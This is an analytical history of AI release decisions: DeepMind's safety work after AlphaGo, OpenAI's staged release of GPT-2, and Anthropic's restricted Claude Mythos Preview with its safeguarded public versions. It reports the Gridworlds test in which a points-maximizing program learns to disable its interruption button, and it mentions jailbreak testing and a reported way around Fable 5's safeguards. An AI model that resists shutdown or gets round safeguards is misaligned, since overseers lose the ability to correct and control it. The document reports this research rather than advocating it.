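DeepMind expanded its published safety research soon after AlphaGo's victories. In 2017 it worked with OpenAI on a program that learned what people wanted by asking them which of two behaviors was better (Meyer, 2017, *Alphabet’s DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*). That November, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced simple test environments covering eight safety problems. Each environment is a small grid on which a program moves one square at a time.

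One environment tests whether a program will let people interrupt it. The program earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per move. On the direct route, it has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted. If that happens, it is held in place until the episode ends and loses about 100 points in total. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

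Suppose the direct route takes 6 moves and the detour takes 12. The direct route is worth 44 points without an interruption and about −100 with one, for an average of −28. The detour is always worth 38. A program that maximizes its points will therefore learn to take the detour and disable its off switch. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the program, that counted only episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores higher on that measure, 44 to 38.

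Leike and colleagues tested two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to earn the visible points fairly well but did badly on the hidden score in this and similar tests. The researchers expected this because neither program could take the hidden score into account.

This work followed AlphaGo, but the evidence points to older causes. In their introduction, Leike and colleagues cite public figures who had called for safety research, and earlier attempts to turn those concerns into technical problems. They do not mention AlphaGo. Rainbow descends from DeepMind's earlier work on Atari video games. Two of the paper's authors also had earlier ties to the subject. Laurent Orseau had published research on interruption in 2016, and Krakovna had helped found an institute concerned with such risks before AlphaGo played Fan.

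Some of DeepMind's founders had been worried for even longer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of the paper, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Legg told TIME that he used to bring up the risks of AGI to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers". Hodson reports that before the 2014 sale, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. The details come from an anonymous source. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

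AlphaGo may still have helped safety work at DeepMind. Hodson argues that favorable publicity gave the company leverage with Google, and a famous company can more easily hire safety researchers and fund their work. But the concern about safety came before the demonstration, as it did in Paul Berg's laboratory. Berg's colleagues worried about an experiment he was planning, but Legg thought the technology that concerned him might be decades away, so DeepMind had little reason to stop working on Go.

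### Alarm outside DeepMind

In January 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo's victory was a sign that little time remained before advanced AI, though Deep Blue's had not been. He was mainly worried that fairly simple learning methods might have captured something basic about human intelligence. He said he had earlier named such a result as a warning sign in private conversation, a claim outsiders cannot check. He and Brundage drew very different lessons from the same games, much as one would expect from his later fire alarm argument.

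Other outsiders were uneasy. When AlphaGo took a 3–0 lead in Seoul, experts said the result showed the need to keep AI under human control, as *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016) reported. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cited news reports of growing fear of AI in South Korea.

Lee's working life changed most visibly. He retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", CNN (2019) reported. In 2024 he said that people had lost their awe for creativity and originality since AI appeared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo had a lasting effect on Lee, but he was its opponent, not one of its builders, and he complained more about what AI had done to Go and to creativity than about danger. Fan, by contrast, became a consultant to DeepMind and told the team that playing AlphaGo had improved his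 game.

### Speeding up the field

Governments and rivals mostly responded by trying to catch up. Soon after the match, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest about $860 million in AI by 2020. She called the country "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo shock", according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. A program that large was probably in preparation before Lee played, so the match may have affected its timing and size more than whether it happened. By the end of March, Fortune (2016) had published a report that a Chinese team planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program.

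China blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat in May 2017, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). On July 20, China's cabinet issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Quartz reported that two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology, points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke's last game, and that Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, overtaking American investors for the first time.

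The evidence that AlphaGo caused this is suggestive but weak. The professors were anonymous, and they said only that the defeats played a role. A national plan covering subjects from courts to Arctic robots must have taken longer than two months to write, so Ke's defeat can hardly have started it. Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the plan, is a more plausible influence. But China had other reasons to invest, including the enormous amount of data its internet companies held.

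A striking result could speed up a field. Rivals learn that the problem can be solved, and they can learn the method from the published paper. Officials and executives can also use the result to justify spending that would have looked extravagant a year earlier. If, as Brundage argues, the result depended heavily on hardware and staff, this effect may be even stronger, because funders can conclude that money can buy progress.

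How much AlphaGo sped up AI progress is unknown. Computer Go was already improving quickly, and modern language models grew largely out of research on translation. But the clearest changes in practice after the match were more spending and more ambitious projects, the opposite of what followed the recombinant DNA results of 1973.

### Why a game is a weak test

AlphaGo was a very good Go program and could do nothing else, so its escape or theft would have done little harm. Its builders could therefore have been deeply worried about future AI and still have seen no point in stopping work on AlphaGo.

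The decision by DeepMind's team to carry on is only weak evidence that it was unworried, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that after a result like this, 95 percent of unworried teams would carry on, and so would 80 percent of worried ones, because stopping would protect nobody. Someone who first put the chance that the team was worried at 50 percent would lower it only to about 46 percent after seeing the team carry on.

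The bird flu researchers' decision to continue was more revealing than the AlphaGo team's, because the bird flu work could have harmed people. Language model builders also had something worth withholding, and their models later alarmed some researchers enough that they changed their work.

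## Release records: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In February 2019, GPT-2 startled people who knew the field, though it wrote far worse than today's models. In *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019), a former OpenAI intern remembered reading through an earlier system's output in late 2016, "trying to find a single sentence that sounded plausible". GPT-2, by contrast, wrote a whole story about English-speaking unicorns.

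OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Getting a good passage usually took a few tries. On subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

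### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI listed four ways people might misuse such a program: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but the company was concerned that a program could do it more cheaply and in much greater quantity.

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment" and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss what such models might do. It also wanted to set an example, because it expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing dangerous work, as biologists and computer security researchers already did.

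Nearly a year before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It acted on that prediction with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who had argued in 2016 that AlphaGo was a smaller advance than it looked, had since joined OpenAI and helped write the announcement. So did Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic and faced a similar decision there.

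### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a *staged release*, which meant publishing weaker versions of the model before stronger ones, with time in between to watch for misuse.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
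| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A model agreement for sharing unpublished models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Four institutions studied how readers responded to GPT-2's text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and how easily software could detect it. Each agreement took long negotiations, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* suggests vetting researchers once for access to several models. It also notes that each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

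#### Misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody doing it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. *Release Strategies* attributes their interest to the press coverage of GPT-2's announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably given some people the idea of misusing the model. They knew little about machine learning and apparently could not act on the idea.

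Searching public forums was a reasonable way to look for amateurs, but intelligence agencies and sophisticated criminals do not plan their operations there. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that the danger was real in principle by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The model produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology.

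#### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to judge news articles that GPT-2 had written by continuing a real article's opening. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. The researchers had picked the best samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might.

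They then repeated the study with automatically selected text. Readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Many readers who noticed a mistake explained it away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI drew different conclusions from these studies at different times. In August, when it released a larger model, it wrote that the results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it said that later results made it more inclined to publish the full version, which was only slightly more convincing than the one already available. The full version did raise credibility by only 0.19 points, but the August release had raised it by 0.65.

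A staged release encourages this kind of reasoning because each version only has to look acceptable next to the previous one. NASA's engineers accepted damage to the shuttle's seals in similarly small steps. Unlike NASA, OpenAI had said in advance that misuse of the August version or a partner's findings could change its plans, and it looked for both.

#### Detection

In May, OpenAI published a simple detector for text written by GPT-2. It correctly classified 88 percent of samples when the machine-written ones came from the smallest version of the model, but only 74 percent when they came from the largest. Random guessing would have been right half the time. By November, a better detector could identify the largest version's text about 95 percent of the time.

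OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a program. A detector that is 95 percent accurate on both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 of the fakes but also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so more than four out of five flagged posts would be genuine. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would catch 9,990 fakes and wrongly flag only 990 posts.

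OpenAI therefore published the full model although readers found its text convincing and detectors could not reliably catch it.

### Copies and imitators

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two graduate students at Brown University published their own version, partly to prove that they could. Neither had a background in language modeling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. NVIDIA had already trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Withholding the full model had kept a similar model off the internet for about six months.

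Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, then changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing time from Google. He published a long defense of his plan and asked people to argue with him. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, convinced him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. Leahy concluded that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

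Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, so withholding it protected nobody. His decision is still good evidence that a researcher with no legal obligation can be persuaded not to release a model. But he gave up much less than someone with a working copy would have.

Other builders of similar models briefly changed their release practices, adopting parts of OpenAI's approach. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their fake-news generator, GROVER, in stages and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as the models already public.

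Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. GROVER's builders likewise argued that a program that generates fake text is the best tool for detecting it. OpenAI's tests partly contradicted these critics. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and beat detectors that used GPT-2 models of about the same size. Training it required GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May, but not necessarily the full model.

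### What lasted after GPT-2

OpenAI abandoned staged release with its next comparable result. In May 2020, less than seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, the company announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It sold access to the model through an online interface instead of publishing it in any size. Users sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, so the company could watch for misuse and cut people off. At first, only approved testers could use it.

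OpenAI gave three plausible reasons for this arrangement, only one of which was about safety. Sales would pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or training methods. "GPT-4 Technical Report" cited competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another author of the GPT-2 announcement, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

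Commercial secrecy and safety restrictions can look alike, but they should protect different things. A spammer needs a working model and has little use for a description of its training data, but that description would help a rival company build its own model. Safety therefore explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 better than its silence about how it trained GPT-4. OpenAI had no language model to sell in February 2019, though it set up a for-profit arm the next month and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. The two motives overlap somewhat, because training details can also help a reckless developer build a dangerous model.

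Competition can also push a company toward openness. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August, OpenAI released two downloadable language models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its most capable models closed. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. This was a more demanding test than its monitoring of forums in 2019.

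GPT-2 passes the five-year test, since OpenAI was still withholding its best models from download in 2024. It had begun doing so in 2019 out of worry about misuse, but by 2024 it was also selling access to the models, and its reasons for withholding them had become largely commercial.

#### Norms for the whole field

Efforts to change publishing across the field had less effect. In 2019 OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to include a statement about the wider effects of their work. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about harmful effects. Such questions can make researchers think, but researchers can answer them without changing what they publish.

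*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who would get early access to a model. Auditors who depend on the developer for access might fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that fear. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some people still recommended staged release, but nobody had agreed on how long the stages should last. It also describes how the method failed in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and someone leaked the full model 12 days later.

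### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

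Attackers could use such a model to steal data or shut down essential services, but defenders could use it to repair the same flaws first. Anthropic therefore tried to give defenders a head start. Eleven launch partners got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source software groups.

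In the model's system card, a document that describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it restricted the model because of the "large increase in capabilities". The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it must take as its models become more capable, did not require the restriction. So the decision was a judgment about a particular result, much closer to the alarm of 1974 than to a biologist's compliance with a funder's rule. It also means that when Anthropic wrote the policy, it failed to anticipate a danger that it later took very seriously.

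Anthropic planned from the start to offer models similar to Claude Mythos Preview to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

#### The public version

The restriction on general use lasted nine weeks. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class model that we’ve made safe for general use". The same day it gave existing Mythos Preview users a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said both versions had the same underlying model, and that Mythos 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more capable.

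The difference between them was *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, less capable model answered instead. Classifiers also looked for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. The system intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping data from all users of these models, including business customers, for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

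On June 2, a week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had yet developed the safeguards Anthropic needed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from calling every existing safeguard insufficient to releasing the model publicly.

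The two June statements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic may have changed what it was willing to accept. On June 2 it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. A week later, to get the model out quickly, it released deliberately imprecise ones that redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A drug researcher would have found Fable 5 much less useful than Mythos 5, but if the filters worked, Anthropic had not sacrificed safety.

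The evidence that the safeguards worked was good but incomplete. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a trick that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

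#### A second withdrawal

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

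By June 30 the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Officials, not the builders, had caused this interruption. Anthropic had urged caution in April, but in June it was defending its product against a government that wanted more caution.

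### Did the two tiers last?

The arrangement continued after the next comparable results. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with safeguards, while security teams had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the public model still passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to other models. OpenAI was using a similar system by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

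However, the restricted tier had become much easier to enter. About 50 organizations had access in April, and in June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more. In October it divided access into three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software and responding to attacks |
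| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. All users must accept data retention or an approved alternative, and Anthropic can withdraw their access.

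Access was first limited to a few dozen chosen organizations and is now open to individuals who pass an identity check, which could be a sign of drift. But the lowest access level permits only defensive work, and Anthropic had said from the beginning that many more defenders would need such models. The evidence of drift would be stronger if the company began to allow offensive work at that level without first testing what applicants did with it.

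Releasing models in two tiers also does not slow the growth of the abilities that caused the alarm. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6 percent without its safeguards, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Anthropic itself still decides who gets most of the access, so the problem the proposed staged release board was meant to solve remains.

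### Why the stronger warning led to a shorter hold

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time before general release | Nine months | Nine weeks, until a safeguarded model of the same class |
| Evidence of danger at the start | Convincing samples and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of serious flaws found in real software |
| Access in the meantime | Smaller versions for everyone, larger ones for selected researchers | About 50 organizations at first, then about 200 |
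| What replaced the hold | Unrestricted publication | A filtered public model and a less restricted one for approved users |

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, but it offered the public a comparable model far sooner. One reason is that Anthropic was taking a smaller step that it could reverse, so it could reasonably act sooner. It kept its model on computers it could control, where it could filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access, as it did on June 12. OpenAI was deciding whether to let people download GPT-2, and it could not take back a file that thousands of people had copied.

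OpenAI lost little income by withholding GPT-2, while Anthropic had paying customers. Anthropic also expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so each month of delay used up more of its lead. In its June announcement, it said it wanted to release Fable 5 both safely and quickly. The public record doesn't show how much the lead mattered to the decision.

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so on the strictest reading it kept its word about that model. But the ability that had alarmed the company did reach the public, with filters in place.

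### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling people that the product is powerful. In 2019 critics accused OpenAI of trying to generate hype. The magazine The Gradient published both sides of the wider argument. *OpenAI* asked the company to publish the model and called its decision "the end of its love affair with open source". *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release and pointed out that even OpenAI was not confident in its concern.

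The same criticism applies to Mythos. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company certainly benefited from the attention. Organizations lobbied it for access for two months, according to Axios, and it planned to charge participants more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for Fable 5. A company also gives up less by withholding a model that it could not serve to everyone anyway. In June, Anthropic warned that demand for Fable 5 might exceed its capacity and planned to remove the model from standard subscriptions after two weeks.

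A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it, so the useful test is whether outsiders can check it. In February 2019, readers could see that GPT-2 wrote well, but nobody could check whether it would make disinformation campaigns worse. In 2026, maintainers of the affected software could check whether the flaws were real, and they repaired the ones that Anthropic described publicly. For many other flaws, the company published a *cryptographic hash*, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw before someone fixes it.

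The launch partners are less independent than they look, since Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, had no such stake, and he titled his 2026 piece *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The charge of marketing is therefore weaker for Mythos than for GPT-2, though marketing may explain some of the publicity in both cases.

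#### False alarms and public trust

Critics also worry that each warning that isn't followed by harm makes people less likely to believe the next one. GPT-2 is the obvious example, because the full model did no known serious harm after its release. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls it harmless in hindsight but argues that the concern was "highly reasonable" at the time. OpenAI did not yet know what it had made or how people would use it.

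Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a company's new model has a 1 in 10 chance of doing serious harm if everyone gets it immediately. Delaying the release would prevent that harm, which would be a loss of 30 units, but the delay itself would be a loss of 1 unit. On average the delay prevents a loss of 3 units, so it is worthwhile. Yet nine times out of ten the model would have done no serious harm anyway, and the company will look foolish for delaying.

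If the chance of harm is only 1 in 100, however, the delay prevents 0.3 units of harm on average and causes 1, so the critics are right. One harmless release can hardly show which estimate was correct, because it would happen 90 percent of the time if the chance of harm were 1 in 10 and 99 percent of the time if it were 1 in 100. A company could therefore defend any number of false alarms by saying it had been prudent.

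It could make that defense more convincing by stating in advance what evidence would end a hold. In 2019, OpenAI named the kinds of evidence that might change its plans, but not how much of it would be enough. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards but did not publish a measure of how good they had to be, so its change of position between June 2 and June 9 is hard to judge from outside.

Little evidence suggests that GPT-2 had made officials stop trusting such warnings by 2026. Companies and governments sought access to Mythos Preview because they believed Anthropic's claims about it. The US government was more skeptical two months later, when the company said Fable 5 was safe enough for everyone.

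## Self-reports: surveys and people who changed course

A company's release records show what it did with a finished model, but not which projects its researchers dropped. Usually the only way to find out is to ask them. In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) asked American life scientists whether worry about bioterrorism had changed their research.

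### What life scientists said they had changed

The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to life scientists who were members of AAAS. AAAS had nearly 65,000 such members and verified e-mail addresses for 24,194 of them. It sent the questionnaire to 10,000 of those 24,194, chosen at random. 1,570 people completed it, a response rate of about 16 percent, and another 384 answered part of it.

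One question asked whether they had changed how they conducted or managed research for fear that someone might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 people who answered, 260, or 15 percent, reported at least one of nine changes. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, a chapter of the same study, gives the numbers:

| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
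| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Moved out of a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting research at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

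People could report several changes, but 146 of the 260 reported only one.

The most common change was talking less about experiments, which was also one of the easiest because scientists could still do them. Far fewer respondents had given up a project or left a research area. Some refusals to collaborate may have had more to do with the collaborators than with the research, because a few respondents described foreign scientists as a security threat. The committee in charge of the survey found those comments disturbing.

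Even so, 15 percent was more than specialists expected. In a show of hands at a biosecurity conference in Budapest in March 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had acted to protect such research.

Little in the published record would have led them to guess higher. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for its journals. Authors had modified four of them because of concerns about misuse, and two more went unpublished because their authors would not provide full methods. Many of the changes reported in the survey happened earlier, while scientists were choosing projects and partners, so journal editors could not see them.

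Among scientists who thought their current work could be misused, 38 percent reported a change, compared with 11 percent of the others. But they were hardly more worried. Respondents put the chance that such research would help someone commit bioterrorism within five years at close to 28 percent on average, whatever kind of research they did. Scientists with risky projects may have had more to change. People who had already changed their work may also have been more likely to think it could be misused.

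Scientists sometimes change course because of regulation, even when it might look like a matter of conscience. From 2002 the US government required laboratories to register their work with *select agents*, a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. All 28 scientists who responded to a separate survey about those rules said they had dropped at least one select-agent project because of them. Their answers show that rules can stop research, but don't show whether the scientists feared their own results.

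### How far to trust the 15 percent

About 83 percent of the scientists who received the questionnaire did not answer the question about changes. The share of all 10,000 who made changes would be 2.6 percent if none of these nonrespondents had made any, 85 percent if all of them had, and about 9 percent if they had made changes half as often as the people who answered.

The true share was probably below 15 percent, because people who worked with dangerous microbes had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them. The National Research Council warned against applying the results to American life scientists in general.

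Another answer suggests the sample was unusual. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, although the committee estimated that fewer than 10 percent of American life scientists could legally be doing so. Some had probably done the work before 2002 or used exempt quantities of a toxin, and others may not have known what was on the list. But if people with a special interest were more likely to respond, the share reporting changes would be inflated too.

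Even when everyone answers a survey, the answers can be wrong. Scientists may want to appear responsible, or may remember a project that ran out of money as one they stopped on principle. People misjudge even their recent work. In an early 2025 study by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

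Some errors would make the figure too low. The question covered only bioterrorism, so it missed anyone who had dropped an experiment for fear of an accident. Someone who had avoided a troubling field from the start might not have called that a change. The survey also didn't record how long each change had lasted, so it can't show whether any of the changes would pass the five-year test.

### What AI researchers think

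The large surveys of AI researchers are even weaker evidence, because they all measure what people believe or say they would do rather than what they do.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had recently written papers on AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They invited almost 100,000 people, of whom 7.6 percent responded, and analyzed 4,260 answers. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3 percent named an existential risk such as human extinction. People who named something else may also have worried about extinction.

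Nearly a quarter named some form of misuse, overuse or careless use. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from users has less reason to stop building. But two thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects.

The survey suggests why concern may not lead researchers to stop. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or control of AI as their main worry (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who did not), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who believe in powerful AI can therefore be alarmed, eager, or both.

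Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But researchers can favor a general slowdown and still go to work as usual, especially if they expect rivals to continue.

Researchers' opinions about publication are better documented for 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers that September and October, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Eighty-four percent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought they must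 always share the trained model. OpenAI's decision to describe GPT-2 but withhold the full version was thus closer to common opinion than the controversy suggested.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers would do if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to. They don't have to act on that answer until their employer makes such a decision, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning.

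Few surveys reach many people who could have built a frontier model. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or other research organizations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, lists only nine participants from frontier AI companies. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has invited staff at six such companies to take an anonymous survey. Its questions about what keeps them from raising concerns come closer to measuring their behavior.

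People who did not build a demonstration may also reconsider their careers. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), 69.9 percent of the young mathematicians who responded said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. This figure measures intentions, and worry about the value of one's work is different from worry about its dangers.

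### What researchers do when someone objects

Changes to papers offer a more direct view of behavior. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference whose reviewers can flag ethical concerns. Reviewers flagged 2,498 papers for the conferences from 2022 to 2026. The conference rejected, or the authors withdrew, 1,857 of these. Nishi and colleagues found later versions of 446 and compared them with the originals:

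- In 217 papers, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern.
- In 153, they mainly changed how they described the work or discussed its harms.
- In 76, or 17 percent, they changed the methods or procedures in question, for instance by removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data.

The complete review histories of 25 papers suggest why so few authors changed their methods. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, as we would expect if they were responding to pressure rather than conviction. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip".

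The study may miss the largest changes, because an author who abandons a paper never resubmits it. Nishi and colleagues did not match the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers to a later version. If ethics flags had led researchers to abandon one in ten of these, that would be about 141 papers, almost twice as many as the 76 with new methods. But some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons, and because the concerns came from reviewers, the authors may not have been alarmed themselves.

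Researchers also give misuse less attention in their papers than their support for review might suggest. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined research on attacking and defending language software and found that most of the papers did not mention misuse. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a different group of researchers, so some of the gap may reflect which field was studied.

### Joseph Rotblat and the physicists who stayed

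Individual histories can show things that surveys leave out, such as what prompted a change and how long it lasted. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He wanted to prevent a Nazi victory and feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

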